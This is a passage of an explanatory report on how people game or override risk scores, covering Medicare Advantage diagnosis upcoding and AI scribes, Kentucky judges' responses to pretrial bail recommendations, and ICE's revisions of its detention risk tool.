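Insurers also use health risk assessments, which sometimes rely on what patients say about their own health. In 2023, insurers received $15 billion for diagnoses that appeared only in these assessments, with no other visit or hospital stay to treat the condition that year. About a fifth of this came from home visits, and the rest came from annual check-ups and introductory visits for new Medicare members. Some insurers also send doctors forms with suggested diagnoses, and pay for each completed form or each diagnosis submitted.

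Several lawsuits allege that insurers used chart reviews only to look for diagnoses to add, although the reviews could also have removed wrong ones. The Justice Department alleged that the health system Kaiser Permanente received about $1 billion in improper payments by adding about half a million diagnoses between 2009 and 2018. Kaiser settled for $556 million in January 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, according to KIOS's *Medicare Advantage insurers face new curbs on overcharges in Trump plan* (2026).

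Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to settle government allegations that it had reported morbid obesity for patients whose recorded body-mass index contradicted the diagnosis, and had failed to remove some codes that its own reviews had found to be wrong. No court ruled on the allegations. The case is described in *Congressional Report and Aetna Settlement Renew Questions About Billions in Taxpayer Spending*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry.

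Government audits give more direct evidence of false entries. The health department's inspector general checked diagnoses it considered high-risk in at least 30 Medicare Advantage contracts and found that medical records did not support 70% of them. For acute strokes that appeared on a single doctor's record with no matching hospital record, the error rate was 96%. The inspector general concluded that the doctors should generally have recorded a history of stroke, which does not raise the payment. Because the auditors chose diagnoses that were likely to be wrong, these rates do not apply to diagnoses in general. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* that more recent audits of one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years.

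### AI tools that draft notes and suggest codes

An *AI scribe* records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. Some scribes also suggest billing codes or search a patient's history for possible diagnoses. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding*, a brief from the US Government Accountability Office, cites surveys in which the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

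The evidence so far suggests that AI scribes increase billing, but it doesn't show how much they increase Medicare risk scores. In a study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), doctors who used a scribe brought in about $3,000 more a year, according to Advisory Board (2026). UCSF says it is unclear whether these doctors provided more care or coded the same care differently. They were also volunteers at a single health system, and may have differed from other doctors in ways that affected their billing. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports a smaller increase of $167 a month per clinician, or about $2,000 a year, associated with seeing more patients.

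Trilliant, a commercial research firm, found that coding for doctors' visits became more intensive at all six health systems it studied. Its analyst, who discusses the results in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, suspects that doctors had previously billed for less work than they did. Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers all agree in private that ambient scribes increase coding intensity.

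There is less evidence on whether the added coding is accurate, and the two most relevant studies support different conclusions. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted notes with the doctors' edited versions. Doctors added expressions of uncertainty more often than they removed them, according to *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026), a summary by the medical-coding company HCC Buddy. This matters for risk scores because Medicare's outpatient rules bar doctors from coding a diagnosis that is only suspected. If a doctor doesn't correct a draft that presents a suspected diagnosis as certain, the diagnosis can be coded and paid for.

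HCC Buddy's *Ambient AI scribes omit more than they invent* (2026) describes a pilot study in which reviewers checked 356 AI-drafted notes and found that accidental omissions were the most common type of error. A scribe that leaves out a chronic condition could lower a risk score. Neither this result nor the previous one measures how many of the diagnoses that scribes add are false.

Scribes will increase overpayment only if they add more diagnoses in private plans than in traditional Medicare, because CMS rescales the scores to the traditional Medicare average. AI that searches old records for diagnoses is more likely to increase overpayment, since traditional Medicare does not use such chart reviews. MedPAC says that some insurers and their contractors appear to use AI to pick out the charts most likely to raise revenue. Even if every diagnosis such a tool finds is correct, it could still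 bias the scores upwards, because nobody is searching as hard for diagnoses to delete.

### Lowering every score

CMS's simplest correction is to reduce all private plans' scores by the same percentage. The law requires a reduction of at least 5.9%. CMS may choose a larger one but never has, and it has kept the minimum for 2027, according to Becker's *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*.

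This reduction brings the average closer to the right level but is unfair to individual insurers. An insurer that codes exactly as doctors in traditional Medicare do ends up with scores 5.9% too low, while one whose scores were 20% too high still has scores about 13% too high. The aid agency in the poverty example had the same problem when it cut every household's payment to make up for those that had gamed the score. MedPAC calculates that a 9.3% cut would correct the average for 2026, but it would penalise light coders more.

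The reduction also barely weakens the incentive to add diagnoses. The 5.9% cut lowers what a vascular disease diagnosis is worth for the 80-year-old man from $3,620 to $3,406, which is still far more than it costs to have a nurse read his chart.

### Dropping the diagnoses that are easiest to inflate

When Geruso and Layton first circulated their study in 2015, Geruso recommended giving less weight to the conditions that insurers can most easily manipulate (UT Austin, *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion*, 2015). CMS followed a similar approach in V28, a revised formula phased in between 2024 and 2026.

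Under V28, insurers get no payment for angina, a type of chest pain that the heaviest-coding contracts had reported 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. They get the same amount for diabetes with or without complications, because private plans had reported complications far more often. MedPAC estimates that in 2024, private plans' scores would have been about 18% too high under the old formula and 9% under the new one. Unlike the flat reduction, V28 generally lowered the scores of heavy coders the most, but there were exceptions. Three insurers whose scores were all between 14% and 15% too high under the old formula were 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% too high under the new one.

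But some of the discarded information was true. A patient whose diabetes has damaged their kidneys probably costs more than a diabetic patient without complications. Paying insurers the same for both gives them a reason to prefer the healthier one, which risk scores are meant to prevent.

When CMS drops diagnoses from the formula, insurers can look harder for the ones that still count. After CMS dropped some from an earlier formula in 2014, coding grew unusually fast between 2014 and 2015. MedPAC expected this to happen again with V28, but the first-year figures were lower than it had projected. One year is too short to tell whether insurers will catch up. CMS expects the trend in coding to raise scores by another 2.5% in 2027.

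In 2027, CMS will also stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that insurers do not link to a specific visit, except for members who have switched insurers (*2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement*, 2026). CMS expects this to lower payments by 1.53%. That is much less than the 6% of payments that MedPAC attributed to chart reviews in 2023, though the two figures use different formulas. Insurers could respond by finding a visit to link the diagnosis to. Richard Kronick, a former federal health researcher, told KIOS that he suspects insurers will eventually find a way around the rule.

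Insurers can also try to change the rules before they take effect. CMS proposed to refit the formula on diagnoses from 2023 and costs from 2024. After receiving nearly 47,000 comments on its 2027 proposals, it kept the version based on data from 2018 and 2019. Patil and Schmidt of Georgetown University find that CMS often softens or delays changes that would cut payments substantially, particularly when the industry objects.

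MedPAC recommends fitting the formula on two years of diagnoses instead of one, so that a condition a doctor in traditional Medicare forgets to record one year may still be in the data from the other. In the 1,000-patient example, this would fill in some of the 100 missing cases and reduce the overpayment without the private insurer having to record fewer diagnoses. MedPAC would also exclude diagnoses that appear only in health risk assessments, then apply a general reduction large enough to remove any remaining difference.

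### Audits

Auditors compare submitted diagnoses with the medical records, and the insurer must repay money for any that the records do not support. For payments up to 2017, CMS audited about 5% of contracts a year, checked 201 members in each, and recovered money only for those members. If a contract has 50,000 members and the insurer submits a false diagnosis worth $3,620 for one of them at random, the insurer's expected repayment is 0.05 × (201 / 50,000) × $3,620, or about 73 cents. A lawsuit can cost an insurer much more, but someone has to discover the problem first, as a former employee did in the Aetna case.

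In 2023 CMS issued a rule that would have let it apply the error rate in the sample to the whole contract, starting with payments for 2018. Under that rule, with the same 5% chance of an audit, the expected repayment on that false diagnosis would be about $181. In 2025 CMS announced that it would audit every contract. Together with the 2023 rule, this would make a false diagnosis unprofitable if the auditors' estimates were accurate.

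Humana sued over the 2023 rule, partly over whether audits should allow for errors in traditional Medicare. Doctors there also record some diagnoses that their notes don't support, and these errors affect how much the formula pays for each diagnosis. If auditors remove unsupported diagnoses only from private plans, the remaining payments may be too low. CMS had planned an allowance for this in 2012 but left it out of the rule. In September 2025 a federal court struck down the rule because CMS had not followed proper procedure in justifying the change, and CMS has appealed.

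On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed changes to the audits, which it estimates could recover about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). But audits can recover money only for diagnoses that the medical record doesn't support. If a chart review finds a real disease that nobody is treating, the diagnosis passes the audit and the insurer keeps the payment.

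## Judges who overrule pretrial risk scores

An American judge's salary doesn't depend on defendants' risk scores, whereas an insurer earns more when a Medicare risk score goes up. Judges also have little need to falsify a score, because they can usually decide against it. But a judge who releases the wrong person may face bad publicity or lose an election.

After an arrest, a judge decides how the defendant can leave jail before the trial. Some defendants go home on a promise to return to court or conditions such as regular check-ins. Others must first pay *money bail*, and those who can't pay stay in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. Defendants can lose their jobs after even a few days in jail, and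 people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

The legal purpose of bail is to bring defendants back to court and protect the public, so a judge must predict what a defendant will do if released. A pretrial risk tool makes this prediction from the records of past defendants. It usually predicts *pretrial misconduct*, which means missing a court date or getting arrested again. An arrest doesn't prove a crime, and many crimes never lead to an arrest, so even a very accurate tool predicts only a proxy for public safety.

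### From a checklist to a recommendation

Kentucky has used pretrial risk assessments since 1976. The version it introduced in March 2011 was a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. A defendant who already had a pending case got 7 points, by far the most for any answer. Prior misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a settled local address each added 2 points. A defendant with all four scored 13, or 14 with a prior felony conviction as well.

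The extra point mattered in this case because 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within 24 hours of booking, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the number of points. The judge decided in a few minutes.

At first the tool gave judges no advice on what to do with the risk level. In June 2011 a new state law, House Bill 463, recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The legislature wanted to reduce the cost of the state's growing jail population. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk", and the law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

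Before the law, judges set no money bail in only 32% of cases, although about 90% were low or moderate risk. Albright (2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*) calculates that a recommendation based on judges' existing habits would have covered only scores below 4, instead of all scores below 14. The legislature chose the higher cut-off because it wanted judges to be more lenient, though the same predictions could have supported either cut-off.

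Overrides are harder to interpret because the tool's three risk levels ranked defendants without giving probabilities. A judge could agree that a moderate-risk defendant was safer than a high-risk one and still require money bail from both, without rejecting the tool's predictions.

### What a judge loses by being wrong

The judge in the earlier threshold calculation was stricter than society because failed releases are visible and needless detentions are not.

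Money bail adds another advantage for the judge. In Albright's model, judges care only about damage to their reputation. A judge who sets no money bail loses an amount M if the defendant misbehaves, which happens with probability p. A judge who sets money bail loses a smaller amount D if the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, which happens with probability q. If the defendant pays and then commits a crime, the judge loses nothing, because the strict decision now looks correct. The judge therefore sets money bail when p × M is more than q × D, or

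p > (q × D) / M.

Suppose half of defendants can't pay, D is 1 and M is 9. The judge will demand money from anyone whose risk is above 0.5 / 9, or about 5.6%. If a lenient recommendation reduces the blame on the judge and lowers M to 4, the threshold rises to 0.5 / 4, or 12.5%. Defendants with risks between 5.6% and 12.5% are then released without having to pay, even though the judge's estimate of their risk hasn't changed.

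Albright has some anecdotal evidence that judges and prosecutors think this way. After bail reform in New York City, judges often remarked in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after his office sought low bail for a man who went on to kill. Critics objected in part that the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. Kentucky's judges are elected, so they have reason to worry about similar criticism.

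### A reform that faded

Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, studied the effects of Kentucky's 2011 law. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), with a larger effect for low- and moderate-risk defendants. By early 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept.

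The release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by only 4 percentage points. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the law's recommendation, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation. The actual rise was probably smaller than the 13-point rise in release without bail because some defendants released without bail would otherwise have paid it and been released anyway.

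It isn't clear why the effect faded. Judges may have become more cautious after some people they released committed crimes, or they may have found that nobody objected when they ignored the recommendation. Kentucky also stopped using this version of the checklist in mid-2013, so some of the later decline could be due to the change of tool.

A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Albright cites, gives a larger estimate of what judges give up. They found that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could reduce the jail population by 42% without raising crime. They compared judges alone with an algorithm alone, which gives a sense of how much good predictions could help. In Kentucky, however, judges kept the final decision, so most of that potential gain depended on them.

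### Separating the recommendation from the score

When a court introduces a risk tool, judges usually start receiving its predictions and recommendations at the same time, so it is hard to tell which changed their decisions. In Kentucky, judges received risk levels before the recommendation was introduced. Albright used this gap to estimate the effect of the recommendation from about 131,000 cases between March 2011 and June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same.

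The simplest comparison is between defendants who got the new recommendation and high-risk defendants, who did not. Before the law, judges set no money bail for about 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. After it, that share rose by 15 percentage points, or about 50%, relative to the high-risk group. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Judges still went against the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered.

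Among its other changes, House Bill 463 required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which could have changed the kind of defendants judges saw. Albright therefore left out cases that should have ended in a citation under the new rules.

A second comparison uses only cases close to the cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly the same, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation of leniency only for those with 13. The table shows how much more often judges set no money bail for defendants just below each cut-off than for those just above it.

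| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Between low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The gap of 6.5 percentage points before the law can't come from a recommendation, because there wasn't one. It probably reflects the word "high" and the larger share of defendants just above the cut-off who had felony convictions. Both differences remained after the law, so subtracting 6.5 from 12.7 leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Judges set no money bail for only 16% of defendants with a score of 14, so this is an increase of about 40%.

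Officers and judges could skip the risk level before the law but had to discuss it afterwards, so some of the 6.2 points might come from judges hearing the level for the first time. The lower cut-off can be used to estimate this effect, because defendants on both sides of it got the same recommendation. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, and from that ratio Albright infers that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Removing the possible effect on the other 20% leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or an increase of 30% to 40%. An earlier version of the study gave 50% for these borderline cases, and McKay reports that figure. The smaller estimate is more reliable, although it depends on less than three months of data from before the law.

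The most convincing evidence comes from defendants who were charged only with misdemeanours and had no points on the checklist. Their low risk was already clear, so judges would have learned nothing from being told about it. Yet the share for whom judges set no money bail rose by about 15 percentage points after the law, from 66%.

Albright concludes that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for a lenient decision that turned out badly. This explanation fits the results, but nobody observed the judges' fear of blame directly. Albright tests it against only one alternative, that a recommendation matters just because it tells judges about risk. Judges may also have changed their decisions because they thought they should respect a law, or because they didn't want to give a reason for an override. Like reduced blame, either motive would increase leniency without changing anyone's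 estimate of risk.

### Different effects for Black and white defendants

The recommendation was the same for everyone with the same score, but judges did not follow it equally for white and Black defendants. Albright (2024, March version) found that the recommendation increased the share of white defendants with no money bail by 17.5 percentage points, compared with 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the shares were about 31% and 30%.

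After the law, Black defendants were 9.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The gap would have been 3.3 points if judges had always followed the recommendation, because Black defendants had higher scores on average (6.4 compared with 5.3) and so were more likely to be classed as high risk. Black defendants were also less likely to avoid money bail than white defendants with identical scores.

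The racial difference could arise because individual judges treated their Black defendants more harshly, or because judges who saw more Black defendants were stricter with everyone. The second explanation accounts for most of the difference. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a few counties more than 30% were. When Albright's analysis accounted for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. On average, when the Black share of a judge's defendants was 10 percentage points higher, the judge's response to the recommendation was 4.1 percentage points smaller.

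Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation protected them less from public criticism. The evidence is weak. The relationship between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants remained after adjusting for crime rates, elections and the judge's experience, but it was not statistically significant after adjusting for whether the county was rural. Something else about cities might therefore explain it. Whatever the reason, the recommendation widened the gap between Black and white defendants, even though it took no account of race, because judges were free to ignore it.

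### Judging overrides when nobody sees the outcome

The Kentucky studies show that judges often overrode the recommendation, but they don't show whether the judges were right. When a judge releases a defendant against the recommendation, the court can check the outcome. But a defendant in jail can't skip a court date, so the record never shows whether detention was necessary.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this problem in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The city's tool gave each defendant one score from 1 to 6 for missing court and another for a new arrest, then combined the two into a recommendation. They studied its use from 2016 to early 2020. The tool recommended release in at least 84% of cases, often with check-ins by phone or in person. The scores predicted misconduct nearly as well as a much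 more sophisticated machine-learning model.

A judge may override the tool because they want to release fewer people overall, or because they disagree about which people are risky. To isolate the second reason, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, the researchers compared that group with the 70% who had the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants better than the algorithm would have less misconduct in the group they released.

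Some of the people in that lowest-scoring 70% had been detained, so their behaviour had to be estimated. The city assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a fairly strict judge released 80% of the low-scoring group, and 14% of those released misbehaved. A more lenient judge released 90%, and 15% misbehaved. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group. If 18% of the people released by the judge under study misbehaved, the judge did 2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

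The real estimates use many judges, and several ways of extending the line gave similar results. Without the random assignment, the data would have been almost useless for estimating the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm. That share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98% under the two extreme assumptions, that every detained defendant would have behaved if released or that every one would have misbehaved.

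### Ninety per cent of judges did worse

Angelova and colleagues found that when judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose whom to override no better than chance. On average, overrides increased the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The good and bad judges had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience. They overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The main difference in their backgrounds was that the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

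The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors that court staff had noted in the file. When Angelova and colleagues asked the judges what mattered in setting money bail, the weaker ones put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more on mental health, drug use and the defendant's ability to pay. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling instead of money bail.

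The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. This makes it less likely that judges looked bad in the comparison just because they had different priorities, as a judge might who worried only about violence and accepted more missed court dates. The results were also similar within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and it covers only one city.

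The method can't show that 90% of judges were protecting themselves, because it detects bad predictions but not excessive caution. A judge might agree with the algorithm about who is risky, but fear bad press and so detain everyone with a risk above 10% instead of 25%. This judge releases fewer people, and the misconduct rate among those released is exactly what the algorithm would have achieved at that lower release rate. By this measure the judge's overrides do no harm, although many of the people detained would have committed no misconduct if released.

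An overcautious judge can also look good, because a judge might choose very well whom to detain and still detain too many people. The better judges were spread evenly across the range of release rates, so some of them released relatively few people.

After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other defendants with low scores. The effect was strongest for defendants who resembled the typical person arrested for such crimes. Angelova and colleagues interpret this as an overreaction to a vivid event that gives the judge almost no information about the next defendant. Albright points out that the judges could also be protecting themselves, if the public pays more attention to lenient judges after such a crime. Fear of that attention would probably lead to much the same decisions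 as an overreaction, which makes the two explanations hard to distinguish here.

Judges in this city also overrode the algorithm for high-risk defendants, including by releasing people it had recommended detaining. Fear of criticism is a poor explanation for these releases, because they expose a judge to more blame.

### Overrides that have little to do with blame

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss (2023) interviewed judges in Pennsylvania and found that they considered a sentencing risk tool useless. Removing their fear of bad publicity would not have made them use it. Sentences also serve purposes other than preventing crime, such as punishment, so a judge can have good reasons to give even an accurate risk prediction little weight. Bail is different because the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

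Doctors, like judges, sometimes depart from formal guidance. A 2022 study by Amy Finkelstein and colleagues, which Angelova and colleagues cite, found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. A conflict of interest is unlikely to explain this, because doctors who take a medication themselves bear the full consequences of a mistake. Their greater knowledge may be the reason. But expertise doesn't always justify an override. Jason Abaluck and colleagues found in 2021 that most departures from guidelines for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by differences in how much those patients would benefit. In hiring, Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who often overrode a job test ended up with worse employees.

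The evidence for human judgement is stronger in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) found that staff overrode erroneous scores, as the county would have wanted. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that overrides also made the differences between Black and white families smaller than they would have been under the algorithm alone.

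In Kentucky, overrides widened the racial gap. The two findings are compatible because they involved different people, decisions and tools. They suggest that a general rule for or against overrides would be a mistake. Overrides can also reduce disparities while making predictions less accurate, or the reverse, so an agency needs to measure both.

### Telling a good override from a self-protective one

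A court can use two comparisons to separate useful overrides from self-protective ones. Angelova and colleagues compared a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Albright compared decisions before and after a change in how much blame a judge would face, with no change in what the judge knew about the defendant. The table shows the expected results if a judge has only one reason for overriding.

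| Reason for overriding | Misconduct compared with the algorithm at the same release rate | Release rate when only the risk of blame changes |
|---|---|---|
| Useful extra information | Lower | Stays the same |
| Poor prediction | Higher | Stays the same |
| Fear of blame | The same | Changes |

Judges will have a mixture of reasons. A judge might both know more than the algorithm and fear bad press. Misconduct would then be lower, and the release rate would still rise when a recommendation protected the judge from blame. Neither comparison alone would reveal both reasons. As noted, the second is also weakened by the possibility that a judge may follow a new recommendation out of respect for the law.

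The court needs to record the score, the recommendation and the decision for every case, and what happened to everyone released. It also has to assign cases to judges at random, or nearly so. Kentucky's judges mostly decide cases in their own counties, where the defendants may differ a lot from those elsewhere, so comparing strict and lenient judges across the state would be misleading. Kentucky's records also don't show what the officer and the judge discussed on the phone.

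Recorded reasons are as unreliable here as they were for the loan clerk, since any judge can say "flight risk". If judges had to name a specific fact the algorithm lacked, such as a new job or a missed medical appointment, the court could later check whether that fact predicted misconduct among the people it released. This would work less well for facts that nearly always lead to detention, because few of the people they apply to would be released.

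Forbidding all overrides would improve the decisions of most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but would lose what the best 10% know. A court that could identify the better judges could give them more freedom than the others. Angelova and colleagues propose teaching the other judges to use the same kinds of information, for example by considering what a defendant can afford before setting bail, but they have not tested whether this works. Training would do little for a judge who already predicts well but detains people to stay out of the news.

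### Taking the decision away from the judge

For minor offences, Kentucky went further and released some people automatically without bail, so no judge had to take the blame for letting them go. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that this programme reduced the total time arrested people spent in detention by 43% and increased missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which is small enough to be chance.

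Automatic release therefore had a drawback, and judges who had demanded money from such people were responding to a real risk. But for a judge worried about their reputation, the missed court dates would have mattered far more than the hours in jail. The state could weigh both, and for low-level offences it might reasonably accept somewhat more missed court dates in exchange for much less detention. This trade-off is harder to justify for serious charges, where a single failure can do much more harm.

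## The detention tool that stopped recommending release

Kentucky kept recommending leniency for most defendants even though judges overrode the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered. Staff at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) similarly resisted a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment, and ICE responded by changing the tool.

ICE holds people whom the government is trying to deport. The law requires it to detain some of them, including people with certain criminal convictions. It can detain the others, release them under supervision, or set a *bond*, a payment of at least $1,500 that lets them leave detention. Immigration detention is civil, so it is not supposed to punish anyone. The Supreme Court has accepted it as a way to stop people from fleeing or endangering the public.

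Officials promised that the tool would tie detention to those two risks and make decisions more consistent across ICE's 24 field offices. ICE tested it in Baltimore and Washington from July 2012 and had extended it nationwide by the end of January 2013. According to *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019), the Obama administration expected officers to favour harsh treatment and hoped the tool would "nudge" them towards leniency while leaving them the final decision.

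### Points for danger and points for flight

The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent agency, kept the scoring secret. Evans and Koulish sued the department for its records and then published the scoring in *Manipulating Risk* (2020).

The tool gave each person one score for danger and another for flight risk. The offence that brought the person to ICE's attention added 2 to 7 points to the danger score, depending on severity, and other convictions could add more. Even without a conviction, a drink-driving or domestic violence charge added 7 points, as many as murder. At first, 0 to 4 points counted as low danger, 5 to 11 as medium and 12 or more as high.

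For flight risk, the tool added points for signs such as a false identity document and subtracted them for ties to the community. A low rating required a score of −5 or less. Someone who had a US citizen spouse (−2), lived with close family (−1), had kept the same address for six months (−1) and had a work permit (−1) scored exactly −5. Without the permit, the same person would have been rated medium.

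The tool then combined the two ratings. The table shows its recommendations for people whom the law did not require ICE to detain. "Bond" means detention unless the person pays, "detain" means detention without the option to pay, and "none" means the tool left the choice to a supervisor.

| Danger | Flight risk | From July 2012 | From January 2014 | From February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
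| Low | Medium | None | Release | None |
| Low | High | Bond | None | None |
| Medium | Low | None | None | None |
| Medium | Medium | None | None | Detain |
| Medium | High | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Low | Bond | Bond | Detain |
| High | Medium | Bond | Detain | Detain |
| High | High | Bond | Detain | Detain |

An ICE officer entered the data and recorded whether they agreed with the recommendation. A supervisor then made the final decision and had to write down a reason for departing from the tool's recommendation. If the tool made no recommendation, the supervisor could detain or release the person without overriding anything.

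### Rewriting the tool to match the overrides

In early 2013, the tool recommended detention without bond in 47% of cases, bond in 33% and release in 0.8%, and left the rest to supervisors. Supervisors released more people than the tool recommended (10%), but they also detained far more without bond (76%) and set a bond for 15%.

Supervisors overrode the tool in about a quarter of cases, most often because it recommended bond for people whom the law required ICE to detain. These people were in *expedited removal*, a fast form of deportation without a hearing. ICE corrected the flaw during 2013.

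The second most common reason was drink driving. Some field offices refused bond to anyone with a drink-driving arrest, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. ICE had told staff that the tool did not replace local bond policy, so a supervisor could follow the office's custom regardless of the score.

In January 2014, ICE changed the tool's scoring. Its headquarters told field offices that the new version would "strengthen alignment" with ICE's priorities and with the decisions staff were already making. Headquarters expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override" the recommendations.

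A recent conviction for drug possession now added 4 points instead of 2, and the highest score that counted as low danger fell from 4 to 3. Someone with one such conviction moved from low to medium danger. So did someone with two recent traffic offences, whose score was still 4. If either of them had a low flight risk, a supervisor could now detain them without overriding a recommendation to release.

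Other changes made the tool more lenient. ICE gave more weight to family ties and made it easier to get a low flight-risk rating, for which a citizen spouse could now be enough. It also reduced the points for petty theft. The new version was harsher on people with criminal records and more lenient toward people with strong ties and no record. Both changes brought it closer to the decisions supervisors were already making.

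Evans and Koulish found no sign that ICE had based these changes on what people did after release. If people with drug convictions had often committed new crimes, raising their scores would have made the tool more accurate. But ICE's memo was about overrides, and a low override rate is a poor measure of accuracy. A tool that predicted each supervisor's decision would never be overridden, even if the supervisors judged risk badly.

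### Which ratings staff objected to

Koulish and Calvo studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. They compared how often staff objected to its recommendations for people with low and high danger ratings. Staff who were only correcting random errors might object about equally often to both, while staff who feared blame for releasing the wrong person should object more often when the rating was low.

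Simply comparing objection rates could mislead, because low-rated and high-rated cases differ in other ways. Suppose one office objects to 40% of low ratings and 30% of high ones, while another objects to 20% and 10%. If the first office handles three quarters of the low-rated cases but only a quarter of the high-rated ones, the overall objection rates are 35% and 15%, a gap of 20 points. With the same mix of offices in both groups, the gap would be 10 points, so the other 10 points come from where the cases were handled.

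Koulish and Calvo used a statistical version of this calculation, called an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. It accounted for the office, its caseload, the person's flight rating and the number of days between the assessment and the closest presidential election, past or future. They call the part of the gap that these differences don't explain "punitive bias".

| Objections by officers | Version 2.3, after the 2012 election | Version 6.3, before the 2016 election |
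|---|---|---|
| Low danger rating | 32.6% | 20.3% |
| High danger rating | 17.8% | 1.7% |
| Gap | 14.9 points | 18.6 points |
| Explained by recorded differences | 10.2 points | 8.7 points |
| Unexplained | 4.7 points | 9.9 points |

By the later version, officers hardly ever objected when the tool rated someone highly dangerous, but they still objected to a fifth of the recommendations for people with low ratings. They objected more often to low danger ratings than to low flight-risk ratings. This fits the idea that they feared blame, since a new crime by someone they released would probably cause them more trouble than a missed hearing.

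"Punitive bias" is a strong name for the unexplained part, because that part includes anything the calculation left out. ICE acknowledged that the tool ignored some relevant facts, such as threats to national security and how long a person had lived in the country lawfully. An officer who knew such a fact might have had a good reason to object. The objection rate also doesn't show whether the officer wanted detention or release. The tool recommended detention for some people with low danger ratings because the law required it, and an officer who objected may have wanted to release them.

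Changes within a single version of the tool are better evidence that something besides the cases influenced staff. As the 2016 election approached, the overall objection rate rose from about 4% to almost 14%, although the scoring stayed the same. Koulish and Calvo found that the objection rate was still related to the election after they accounted for the changing mix of cases.

On 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union announced its support for Donald Trump. Officers objected to an average of 26% of low danger ratings in the surrounding weeks, but to 43.5% the day after the announcement and 53.1% the following day. The size of this jump is uncertain, because the regression for the same weeks gives an average objection rate of only 7.4% for low danger ratings.

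The January 2014 memo is the clearest evidence that overrides led ICE to rewrite the tool. Later changes had other causes too, including new instructions from two presidents.

### Date of entry replaces flight risk

In November 2014, President Obama announced new deportation priorities, which included people who had entered the country illegally since the start of that year. ICE revised the tool in February 2015 to match them. Entering without permission after 1 January 2014 added 14 points for flight risk, and a high rating began at 9. Community ties could remove at most 6 points, which left a score of 8, near the top of the medium range.

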